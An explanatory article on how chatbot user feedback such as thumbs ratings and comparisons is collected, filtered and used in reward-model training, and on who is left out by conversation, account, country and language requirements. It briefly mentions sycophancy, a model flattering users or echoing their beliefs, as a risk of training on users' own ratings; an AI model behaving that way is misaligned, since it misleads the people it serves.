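# Who gives feedback to deployed language models, and how interface requirements select them

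## How reactions from chatbot users become training data

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a text-generating program, called a language model, that people talk to through a web page or an app. User feedback is a user's judgment or correction of the chatbot's responses. It is usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a response, sometimes with a written comment, though companies can also infer approval or annoyance from what people type next. Companies train later models on some of this feedback, so the people who give it have a small influence on how the chatbot responds to everyone else. They are the people who can use the product, hold a conversation with it, notice the feedback feature and bother to use it.

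### Paid annotators and users

Most human judgments in model training still come from paid annotators, who judge or write responses under a developer's instructions. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries and long instructions on priorities and corner cases.

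Those instructions let the developer decide what counts as a good response. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI steered GPT-4 partly by telling contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. A developer can also check annotators' work, for instance by including questions with known answers or by asking the same question twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that such checks don't suit users, because the developer doesn't control what they ask or whether they judge anything a second time. Users know better than any annotator what they wanted from their question, but they have no particular reason to judge carefully, and some will click at random.

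Another difference is that users rate responses to their own prompts, whereas a developer can have one annotator write a prompt and another judge the answers. Lambert raises as an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, whether the same person should do both. The concern is that this could encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with what they already believe.

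### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is feedback that users give on purpose through a feature made for it. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, lists the features available in May of that year: thumbs buttons, a text window that opened after a press, and a question after each regenerated response about whether it was better than the original, worse or the same. ChatGPT has also occasionally shown users two responses to one request and asked them to pick the better one.

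Implicit feedback is a judgment that the company infers from what users do or write anyway, such as rephrasing a request or complaining in the next message. Search engines have long treated a click on a result as a sort of vote for it (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 2026). Chatbot users seldom click on links, so researchers have looked for substitutes in chat logs. Most of the usable signals there are short retries and terse follow-ups, according to the survey of this work in *Feedback by Design* (2026).

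Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid online workers as they questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. A model given only the text correctly predicted which of two responses a worker preferred 55% of the time, where chance would be 50%. With the recordings, its accuracy rose to 64%. Behaviour therefore carries some information about preference, at least among paid workers who agreed to be tracked. How well a company could infer preferences from the behaviour of ordinary users is still unknown.

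Implicit feedback is appealing because it can include users who never find the feedback button, but it still excludes people who don't use the chatbot.

### From a reaction to a stored record

Before people can rate a chatbot's response, they need a device, an internet connection, usually an account, and a language in which the system works tolerably. They must then write something and get a response, because the rating buttons appear under responses, and then react to it. People drop out at each of these steps, and the company has almost no data on those who drop out early.

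The company decides whether to record a user's reaction and how to use it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when someone presses thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and de-links it from the user's ID before using it. De-linking is good for privacy, but it may also make it harder for the people who analyse the feedback to tell whether a thousand ratings came from a thousand users or from fifty.

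Companies rarely describe the steps after storage. The fullest account is an old one, of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, worked with conversations from adults in the United States who had accepted terms allowing the release of their data. The team proceeded roughly as follows:

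1. They removed identifying information from the conversations.
2. They kept the thumbs and the multiple-choice reasons that followed a thumbs-down. They left the free-form comments out of this work.
3. They sorted conversations with an automatic classifier, because around 30% of participants had baited the bot or sent it toxic messages.
4. They paid crowdworkers, three to a message, to judge a sample of messages again.
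5. They trained a model on the users' feedback together with the crowdworkers' judgments, and used it to label messages as good or bad.
6. They retrained the chatbot to make good messages more likely and bad ones less likely.

Even when a user explained in writing what was wrong with a response, only the thumb rating and the ticked box were used. Paid workers returned at the fourth step to check the volunteers' feedback.

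Filtering can also remove whole people. Cai and Li propose a method for spotting careless users in a comparison mode. The company shows each user pairs of responses, one from a stronger model A and one from a weaker model B, and watches how often the user picks A. They assume that

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

where p is the share of the whole population that would prefer A's response, and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone tossing a coin to 1 for a perfect annotator. If A wins 70% of the time in the population, a fully attentive user should pick it about 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60% and a coin-tosser 50%. The company estimates η from each user's history and trains only on the attentive.

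This is a sensible way to remove noise, and Cai and Li report that it improved the trained models. But under this equation, a user who reads every word and likes B's plainer style often enough to choose it half the time is indistinguishable from one who chooses at random, so the filter discards both. Any filter that treats agreement with the majority as a sign of quality will have the same problem. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their prompts differ a lot, which would help when people ask about different things but may not help when they have different tastes. Their method is a research proposal, and there is no public evidence that any company filters this way.

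### How a thumb and a comparison train a model

Once the records are clean enough, a developer can use them in several ways. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first use the records to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would judge a response. Then the chatbot responds to many prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. A model does the scoring because this stage produces far more responses than people could read.

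The usual raw material for a reward model is the comparison: one prompt, a response that somebody preferred, and a response that they rejected. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. A rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and still be confident about which of two is better. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

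P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will choose each one 50% of the time. If A is one point ahead, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A is two points ahead, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. A score on its own therefore does not measure how good a response is. The response that wins a comparison may also be wrong, because both may be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people may prefer a response because it is longer or sounds sure of itself.

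A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response against the user's own standard, so it depends partly on how strict the user is. A generous user might give two responses a thumbs-up and a strict user might give both a thumbs-down, yet if asked to choose, they could easily pick the same one. Asking for a comparison removes the effect of their general strictness. A thumbs-down also doesn't show what a better response would have looked like.

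The company decides when to ask users to compare responses, whereas users decide when to give a thumbs up or thumbs down. A user who gives neither may be satisfied, indifferent or unaware of the button.

Developers can still train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They can fit a reward model that estimates the probability that a response will get a positive reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with heart reactions, which they class as implicit feedback though users leave them on purpose. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on single labels, for which Lambert points to a method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. They could also gather well-rated responses into a fine-tuning set for the chatbot to learn to imitate.

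Some feedback is used only as a product metric and not for training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both uses. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These results can affect which model everybody gets. In April 2025, OpenAI also added the ratings as an extra reward signal when training an update to GPT-4o.

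Once trained, a reward model scores responses to any prompt, including prompts from people who have never rated anything. Whatever preferences it learned from the people who did react therefore affect how it scores responses for everyone.

### A documented case: GPT-4

GPT-4, released in March 2023, is still a rare case in which a company has confirmed in writing the whole route from user reactions to training data. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote that to reduce hallucinations (confident statements that are false), it collected real ChatGPT responses that users had flagged as not factual, as well as additional labelled comparisons, which it used to train its reward models.

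The wording is vague, but the flags seem to have shown OpenAI where the model was failing, while the added comparisons supplied the better and worse responses that a reward model needs. OpenAI did not state who labelled those comparisons. Elsewhere in the same report its rankings come from human trainers, so paid workers may well have made the final judgments on what users had flagged. OpenAI did not say how many flags it received or how many people left them.

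OpenAI reported that GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from about 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. But the reward models trained on user feedback also learned from comparisons that GPT-4 had generated by checking and rewriting its own responses. OpenAI reported the gain for all these measures together, so nobody outside the company can say how much of it came from users.

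### Who is missing, in the terms of survey research

Survey researchers have long studied this kind of problem, and their vocabulary fits it well. For example, a town library might leave comment cards on its front desk to find out whether residents would like later opening hours.

The target population is the group whose views the library wants to learn, here the town's 4,000 adults. Only 1,000 of them ever visit, so the other 3,000 have no chance of seeing a card. Leaving them out causes coverage error, which exists before anyone fills in a card. *TED-On* (2019), a guide to errors in data from online platforms, takes this point from survey textbooks.

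Of the 1,000 visitors, 100 fill in a card, and 80% of those want later hours. If only 40% of the visitors who ignored the cards want the same, the true share among all visitors is 44%, and the cards overstate it by 36 points. This error is called nonresponse bias, and it arises because people who respond differ from those who could respond but don't. NCES's *Statistical Standards*, the rulebook of the US education statistics agency, estimates the bias by multiplying the nonresponse rate by the difference between the two groups, which here gives 0.9 × 40, or 36 points.

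Now suppose that 70% of the residents who never visit want later hours, many of them because the library shuts before they finish work. The share for the whole town is then 63.5%. Coverage error has lowered the librarian's result by 19.5 points and nonresponse bias has raised it by 36, but the librarian can't detect either error from the resulting figure of 80%. Collecting more cards from the same sort of people would make that figure seem more reliable without correcting it.

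Whether a chatbot's feedback data has coverage error depends on whom the company means to represent. If the target population is current users, people who never signed up are outside it. If the target is everyone the chatbot may affect, or everyone who might use it if it worked better for them, the absence of those people is coverage error, and encouraging users to rate responses will not fix it. In either case, a user who reads responses but never rates them is a nonrespondent.

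These errors can carry over into trained models. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) reports that models for detecting offensive language performed worse when their labels came from an unrepresentative pool of annotators. The experiment involved annotators rather than chatbot users, and a narrow task, but a reward model also learns from labels and can't detect whose are missing.

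To measure the errors for a real chatbot, an outsider would need to know who uses it, who reacts and whose reactions are kept after filtering. Companies publish little of this. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, and training data and the use of models after release were among the most opaque subjects. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies in between. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that they often lacked essential information about how the companies handle chats. Users can usually find out that a thumbs-up may be used in training, but very little about the other people whose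 reactions are used.

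## The requirement to converse before giving feedback

The conversation requirement is the rule that people must prompt a chatbot before they can rate it. A teacher who thinks ChatGPT writes homework too readily, for example, has to ask it for an essay before pressing thumbs-down. Cooper and Zafiroglu analysed the requirement together with ChatGPT's other feedback features to find out how their design limits who can influence the model and what those people can tell its developer.

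### Six mechanisms and three conditions

The analysis uses the idea of an affordance, which is what a feature of a technology makes possible, easy, hard or impossible for a given person. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in the 1970s, partly from work on how wartime pilots interacted with their aircraft, and Don Norman later brought it into design. The sociologist Jenny Davis thought that researchers often used it too crudely, as if a technology either allows an action or doesn't, equally for everyone.

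A post on the sociology site The Society Pages traces Davis's alternative to a student's question about a wooden fence and a rope around a property. Both are meant to keep people out, but a fence stops them, whereas a rope only signals that they should stay away. The post proposed the verbs request, demand, allow and encourage to describe such differences in force. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) added discourage and refuse. Davis calls the six verbs the mechanisms of affordance.

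The same design can affect two people differently, so the framework also has three conditions, which Davis defined in an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*. Perception is what someone knows about a technology's functions, dexterity is their skill and capacity to operate it, and cultural and institutional legitimacy is how much social support they have in using it. A thumbs-down icon is of little use to someone who thinks it is decoration, can't operate the page, or assumes the company doesn't want their opinion.

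The table gives the meaning of each mechanism and Cooper and Zafiroglu's finding for ChatGPT.

| Mechanism | Meaning | Finding for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The design suggests an action, which people can ignore | Feedback in terms of whether a response was helpful, honest and harmless |
| Demand | People can't go on without the action | Prompting ChatGPT before giving feedback |
| Encourage | The design makes the action easy or attractive | Thumbs ratings, ratings of regenerated responses, and comments about performance |
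| Discourage | The design makes the action awkward | Feedback from groups, and discussion among users |
| Refuse | The design makes the action impossible | Changing feedback later |
| Allow | The design leaves people free to act | Discussing ChatGPT elsewhere, such as on social media |

Some of these findings are better supported than others. The request is easy to verify because in May 2023 the comment windows had checkboxes that matched the three adjectives. A year later, a list of complaint categories had replaced the empty text box that users saw after pressing thumbs-down. ChatGPT's occasional side-by-side comparison is also a request, though some users experience it as more than that. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one user objects to doing unpaid testing and reports deleting the chat whenever the comparison appears.

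The design alone also makes the finding about groups plausible. Ten nurses who agree that ChatGPT gives poor advice on wound care can't submit a joint judgment. Each has to rate a response in their own account and can't see what the others wrote.

Users could not change their feedback because OpenAI had not provided a way to edit a rating. Cooper and Zafiroglu point to randomness, which explains only why a workaround fails. Users could enter the same prompt again and rate the new response, but ChatGPT generates text partly at random, so the new response would probably differ from the one they first rated.

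The last row fits the framework least well, since people can complain about ChatGPT on social media whatever its interface looks like. Of the 526 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 103 had given feedback about ChatGPT through some other channel, most often Twitter. Only ten had contacted OpenAI directly. Nobody outside the company knows whether social media discussions reach the people who train the models.

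### What the demand rules out

The conversation requirement excludes non-users and limits users to giving feedback on responses they received. Suppose an employer asks ChatGPT about a job applicant, and it falsely responds that the applicant once lost a job for theft. The employer could flag the response but has no reason to doubt it, and the applicant, who would know it was false, never sees it. If the applicant asks ChatGPT the same question, it may give a harmless answer, leaving the applicant with no false response to flag.

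If the employer publishes the conversation as a shared link, however, anyone who opens the link can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* The person reporting describes the problem and chooses a category for it. OpenAI also has a general form, *Report content*, which asks for the web address of the offending material, but most conversations are private and have no public address. Unlike ratings, these reports help OpenAI decide whether to act against harmful or illegal content, so they aren't meant for a merely bad response to an ordinary question.

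The requirement also limits what feedback can be about. A rating applies to one response, so it is a poor way to express a view on whether schools should use chatbots, or whether a chatbot should offer emotional support at all. OpenAI once asked for broader comments, in a competition that ran from ChatGPT's launch until the end of December 2022. Entrants described risks and harms in their own words on a web form and could win $500 in credits for OpenAI's services. Cooper and Zafiroglu say feedback has since narrowed from free-form accounts to comment windows to single buttons. They attribute this to what OpenAI could easily process, which seems likely, although OpenAI has not explained the change.

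### The survey of May 2023

To find out how people used the features, Cooper and Zafiroglu posted an online questionnaire in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. They advertised it on their social media accounts, on forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, and on a ChatGPT chat server. Because these channels would mostly reach people already interested in AI, they also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

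The survey received 526 usable responses. Men made up 63.1% of respondents, and over three quarters were aged 18 to 34. More than half lived in continental Europe, but only 23 lived in North America and nine in Asia. About 41% had used AI or data science tools for more than casual exploration before ChatGPT. Only about one in six American adults had tried ChatGPT at the time, so the respondents were early users. The user base has changed since then, and Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the gender gap among users has narrowed dramatically.

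Thumbs ratings were the most common type of feedback. Of the respondents, 76.0% had left one, 62.9% had rated a regenerated response, and 29.0% had written a comment. The first two groups overlapped heavily. Over half of those who used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are self-reported, and Cooper and Zafiroglu could not compare them with OpenAI's records.

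In total, 84.2% of respondents had used at least one of the three types. This figure mostly reflects whom the researchers invited, so it can't be read as a response rate. In the forum post *Have you submitted feedback about ChatGPT?*, Cooper invited people who had used ChatGPT "AND submitted feedback through the interface". On Prolific, a screening questionnaire asked about feedback before anyone could take the main survey.

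Of the remaining respondents, 78 explained why they had not given feedback: 27 (34.6%) didn't know about the option, 21 lacked the time or interest, 17 were satisfied and felt no need, and seven weren't sure how to do it. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing. In Davis's terms, the most common obstacle was perception. But the survey wasn't meant for people who hadn't given feedback, so we can't use these 27 answers to estimate what share of all users overlook the buttons.

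Respondents who had written comments also gave their motives. They could tick several and then had to name a main one. The researchers gave one point for each tick and two for each main choice. "To contribute to AI development" came first with 159 points, followed by giving feedback on a particular use (94), reporting a bug (74) and suggesting features (73). Social or ethical concerns received 32.

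Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design of the features steers people towards performance and away from ethics. That may be right, but the survey results also fit a simpler explanation, that people who use ChatGPT for essays and code mostly have complaints about essays and code. Telling the two apart would require giving similar users different feedback forms and comparing what they wrote. The most popular motive, wanting to contribute to AI development, is also ambiguous because people can have ethical reasons for it. Only 17 of the 152 people had received any follow-up from OpenAI.

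Most respondents reported few difficulties with the three conditions. Over three quarters were confident that they could evaluate systems like ChatGPT and give feedback on them, and 95.1% of those who had used the features found it easy. On dexterity, 77.3% reported no barriers to using ChatGPT or giving feedback, while the rest most often mentioned language and internet connections. These figures are reassuring about the people who answered, but the survey was online and in English. Someone with a poor connection and little English would have been unlikely to answer it, and even less likely to have given ChatGPT feedback beforehand. Cooper and Zafiroglu's most consequential claim, which they make under legitimacy, is that the features appeal more to people who use ChatGPT often and know about AI.

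### Do the features favour experienced users?

The evidence for this claim comes from 40 statistical tests, each of which checked whether two survey answers were related. A test normally counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that unrelated answers would produce a pattern at least that strong less than 5% of the time. With 40 tests, about two would pass by luck even if nothing were related to anything. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a stricter limit for the smaller ones:

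limit for the k-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × k / 40

The eighth smallest p-value was 0.009, just under its limit of 0.010. The ninth was 0.013, above its limit of about 0.011, and all the larger p-values also exceeded their limits. Of the eighteen results with p-values below 0.05, eight remained significant after the correction.

Most of those eight have little to do with who gives feedback. The strongest shows that people who use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also tend to rate regenerated responses. Three link confidence to age, to following AI news and to training in AI. In another, people who had worked in AI were more likely to report barriers, perhaps because they tried more things.

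Frequent users were more likely to have used the thumbs buttons (Cramér's V = 0.166), people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments (0.154), and commenting varied by region (0.192). Cramér's V measures the strength of a relationship on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

These values are low but not trivial. Given the proportions in the survey, a value of 0.154 corresponds to a gap of about 15 percentage points. Among people who had used the thumbs, roughly 47% of those with earlier AI experience had also written a comment, compared with 32% of the others.

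AI experience made almost no difference to whether people used the thumbs, though. Cramér's V was between 0.03 and 0.04 for earlier use of AI tools, training in AI and working in the field. The relationship between frequent use and written comments was also not significant after the correction. The survey asked whether people had ever pressed a thumb, and frequent users had had more chances to do so, so they would be more likely to have pressed one even if the button appealed to everyone equally.

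The recruitment could also hide real differences between groups. Suppose that 20% of AI professionals and 5% of other users ever rate a response. A survey that admits only people who have rated one would find a rate of 100% in both groups, and the fourfold difference would disappear. This survey was not quite that strict, but it also favoured people who had rated responses. The claim about experienced users may well be right, but the survey is too weak to settle it. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe their results as exploratory and don't generalise from them to all ChatGPT users.

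### Entry rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Arena

The conversation requirement remains, although other barriers have been removed. Until April 2024, people had to create an account with an email address and a phone number to use ChatGPT. OpenAI then dropped the account requirement, as it announced in *Start using ChatGPT instantly*. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, visitors can now type a prompt without an account, but they can hold only one conversation at a time and can't save it. People in Europe outside the United Kingdom still need an account. OpenAI doesn't state on that page whether visitors without an account can rate responses.

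When ChatGPT stopped requiring a login, Tech.co's *Use ChatGPT Without Logging In* noted that Claude and Google's Gemini still required an account. Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback, which suggests that the people who rate Claude still have accounts. As in ChatGPT, they must enter a prompt and receive a response before they can give a thumbs up or down.

Even when a company is the one to ask for an opinion, it usually asks about the user's own conversation. Google's *Feedback policies*, for example, explain that users of AI Studio, a site for trying Google's models, may occasionally see two responses to their prompt and have to choose one.

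Chatbot Arena differs because its purpose is to collect judgments. It opened in April 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and was called Arena by early 2026. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*, visitors enter a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and visitors vote for the better response before learning which models they were. Hiding the names stops people from voting based on brand. Registration is optional. Visitors can also choose the models, but only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official rankings, according to *Chatbot Arena Explained*, a guide from the chatbot vendor MessengerBot.

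Arena's votes can also influence the models. LMArena explained under its former name that companies testing models there learn which phrasing, code or tone people prefer. Voting in Arena requires less commitment to any one company than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, because someone who would never sign up for Claude can still judge its responses. But voters still have to visit a website for comparing AI models and write a prompt, which probably appeals more to enthusiasts than to people who just want help with a letter. People who come to test models may also ask riddles that they would never ask in daily life.

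### Reasons to require a conversation

Users know why they asked for something. A father who asks for a week of dinners without nuts knows whether his daughter is the one with the allergy and whether she would eat lentils. A stranger who reads the same response can only judge whether it looks like a good meal plan. Researchers who evaluate chatbots increasingly care about the user's experience. *Feedback by Design* cites HALIE, a framework that assesses the whole interaction from the user's point of view, including whether people enjoyed it and felt that the result was their own.

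The father can judge from first-hand knowledge whether the plan suits his family, but if he asks whether a sauce contains traces of nuts, he is asking because he doesn't know. *Feedback by Design* interviewed 16 regular users about what stops them from giving good feedback and identified verifiability as one of four barriers. A rating from the person who asked is strong evidence about what that person wanted but weaker evidence about whether the response was true.

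The requirement also ties each judgment to a real task. A company that pays people to write prompts gets the tasks those people think of, whereas users bring their own tax forms and broken code. The conversation also supplies an example, without which a general remark that ChatGPT is too wordy is hard to use in training.

This is a good reason to collect conversations, but the person who judges a response doesn't have to be the person who asked for it. In Meta's BlenderBot 3 project, paid workers judged messages from other people's conversations. A company could show a consenting user's conversation to somebody who has never used a chatbot and ask what they think of it. That person would know less about what the user wanted, but the company would get a judgment it can't collect through feedback buttons.

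Another argument for the requirement is that it makes mass voting harder. If OpenAI put a public poll on its website about how ChatGPT should describe a certain politician, a campaign could flood it with votes overnight. With ratings, each supporter has to raise the subject, wait for a response and then rate it, and the company can look for thousands of suspiciously similar prompts. But typing a sentence takes little effort for an organised campaign, and even less with a script. It may take more effort for an honest person who finds typing difficult, so the requirement could deter some of the people a company would most like to hear from.

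### People whom the requirement leaves out

Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, argue that developers learn too little about people who don't use chatbots. They cite a June 2025 survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. They also interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chatbots, and ran an online survey of 136 such people and 94 regular users.

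The two groups in the survey wanted help with different things. Non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to include physical tasks among their top three priorities, and 60% more likely to include caring for others. Regular users more often chose writing, creative work and navigating technology. If a developer learns what matters from its users' conversations and ratings, it will hear more about writing, creative work and technology than about physical tasks and caring for others.

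For part of the difference, the causation probably runs the other way. People whose main problems are physical may ignore chatbots because a chatbot can't lift a mattress, and in that case their ratings would not improve it. But the interviews also include problems that a chatbot could help with, such as scheduling mixed groups of schoolchildren, coordinating a project among several people and understanding insurance policies. Many interviewees were not opposed to chatbots either. One had been waiting for a younger sister to explain ChatGPT, but she never had.

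Access to ChatGPT without an account, now available in many countries, doesn't ensure that everyone who wants to be heard can give feedback, because some people wouldn't know what to type. Zhou and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is whether people find the technology usable and relevant, rather than whether they can physically reach it. Paid annotators don't automatically fill the gap, because people who do paid tasks online are unusually familiar with chatbots. According to Zhou and colleagues, only 5% of such workers in the United States had never used one.

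A novelist who avoids ChatGPT because she objects to AI companies using people's writing can't rate it without giving OpenAI some writing to use. By default, OpenAI trains its models on what people type into ChatGPT, with or without an account. Users can turn this off, but if they then press thumbs-down, the whole conversation becomes available for training anyway, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Product ratings were arguably never meant for such objections, and the novelist can write to OpenAI or to a newspaper instead. If so, OpenAI shouldn't treat its ratings as a measure of what the public thinks of ChatGPT.

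Groups have a similar difficulty. A teachers' union may know more about how chatbots affect homework than any one teacher, because it hears from thousands of schools, but it has no conversation of its own to rate. It could ask its members to press thumbs-down, but to OpenAI this would look like many unconnected people disliking different essays. OpenAI would not learn the union's reasons or that its members had discussed them.

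Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that companies should discuss the purposes of chatbots with the groups chatbots affect, including people who don't use them, instead of recruiting more and different people to press the same feedback buttons. Some companies have experimented with public consultations. The argument is persuasive for questions of purpose, since no number of rated essays would settle whether a school should allow chatbots, but less so for the quality of answers. If ChatGPT explains insurance badly to people who have never dealt with an insurer online, ratings from more of those people would help to fix it, and the practical problem is getting them to start using ChatGPT.

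## Who can become a user, and whose feedback may be kept

People can use a chatbot only if the company offers it where they live, in a language they can write and at a price they can pay. When they rate a response, the company can train on the rating only if its own data rules allow it.

### Countries, ages, languages and prices

OpenAI offers ChatGPT only in the countries on a published list and may block or suspend the accounts of people who use it elsewhere (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*). It also blocks people who try to pay with a method from an unlisted country (OpenAI, *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*). *Countries where ChatGPT is banned in 2026*, a guide on the site of the AI vendor Moveo, counts about 20 countries with a block or restriction. Some governments, including those of China, Russia and Iran, block ChatGPT themselves, while in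 other countries OpenAI has chosen not to offer it. OpenAI probably receives little feedback from these countries, since people who get around a block still risk losing their accounts.

Teenagers can use ChatGPT, and a parent with a linked account can control whether OpenAI trains on the teenager's conversations. But OpenAI leaves under-18s out of its published usage statistics, so outsiders can't tell what share of users are minors. King and colleagues found that four of the six American developers they studied appear to include children's chats in their training data. Some minors may therefore influence models without appearing in any published description of users.

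Language excludes fewer people than it once did. In June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active adult users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown the most relative to their share in July 2023. These figures don't measure how well ChatGPT works in those languages. OpenAI counts people as active if they have sent a message in the past week, so someone who gives up after a few clumsy responses is no longer counted a week later.

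Because ChatGPT has a free version, price mostly affects how much people can use it. Nairametrics (2025) reported that OpenAI had extended a cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, to 16 more Asian countries for about $5 a month. ChatGPT Go has higher daily message limits than the free version, so people who stay on the free version reach their limit sooner and have fewer responses to rate.

Every user still needs an internet connection. Chatterji and colleagues measured how common ChatGPT was in each country by dividing its users by the number of people online. If a country has twenty million people, of whom ten million are online and two million use ChatGPT, this method gives 20%, although only 10% of the population uses it.

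### Who uses ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues, economists from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, could analyse account data that outsiders can't see. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, around 10% of the world's adults. The true number of people is somewhat lower because some have more than one account.

OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. They checked the names on about 1.1 million accounts against public lists that link names to gender, and set aside names that were ambiguous or missing. In the first few months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of active users with a classifiable name had a typically masculine one. By June 2025 the share had fallen to 48%. The lists will misclassify some people, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of 32 percentage points.

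*How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by the first quarter of 2026, users with typically feminine names made up over half of those OpenAI could classify. The share varies widely by country. OpenAI lists Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali as the countries where usage is most concentrated among people with masculine names, while feminine names are well ahead in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia. India still has a gender gap, although OpenAI reports that it is beginning to narrow. Feedback from Pakistan could therefore come mostly from men even if feedback worldwide came equally from both sexes.

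Men and women also use ChatGPT for somewhat different things. Chatterji and colleagues found that users with feminine names sent relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, and users with masculine names sent relatively more about technical help, finding information and making images. Even if everyone rated responses equally often, men would probably have more influence on how ChatGPT handles technical questions than on how it helps with writing.

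Among adults who gave their age when they registered for ChatGPT, those aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of messages. Their share of users could be much smaller. If a quarter of adult users were under 26 and each sent two and a half times as many messages as an older user, the younger group would send about 45% of the total. For feedback, the share of messages is arguably more useful than the share of users, because every response gives the user another chance to press a feedback button. OpenAI reports that in early 2026 users under 35 still sent the largest share of messages, but the share from users over 35 was growing.

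Between May 2024 and May 2025, ChatGPT grew disproportionately in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000. According to OpenAI's 2026 figures, Africa and Asia have had the fastest relative growth since July 2023. But a country that goes from 10,000 users to 100,000 has grown tenfold and still has few users. In early 2026, Haiti rose nine places in the ranking of countries by messages per person, but only to 82nd, and Tanzania rose six places, to 96th.

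Chatterji and colleagues analysed only messages from adults who were logged in to a personal account and had not opted out of training, and they excluded deleted conversations. These exclusions make the study a less complete description of ChatGPT's users, but arguably a better one of the people whose conversations OpenAI can train on. OpenAI still publishes such data for personal accounts, and warns in *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, that they probably underrepresent business and technical uses.

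### Chatbot users and non-users in the United States

Company data can't describe people who have never used the product. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, using a panel recruited to represent all US adults. Overall, 49% said they ever used a chatbot and 51% said they didn't (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table, from Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), shows how use and confidence vary with age.

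| Age | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Ever use ChatGPT | Ever use Claude | Extremely or very confident in using chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 61% | 10% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 55% | 9% | 23% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 37% | 4% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 19% | 1% | 6% |

All these percentages are shares of the whole age group, including people who don't use chatbots. Dividing the last column by the first gives a rough figure for users alone. Nearly half of users under 30 are very confident, compared with about a quarter of those aged 65 and over. Older Americans are less likely to use chatbots, and those who do feel less confident, which might also make them less willing to judge a response.

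Each company also has a different group of users. About 20% of Americans aged 65 and over use ChatGPT, but only 1% use Claude, so Anthropic can get feedback from very few of them, however easy its feedback buttons are to use.

Chatbot use also rose with income. Gizmodo reported that in Pew's survey, 66% of people with upper incomes used chatbots, compared with 49% with middle incomes and 41% with lower incomes. White, Black and Hispanic adults used them at similar rates, between 46% and 49%. The figure for Asian adults was 70%, but Pew's estimate for this group represents only English speakers.

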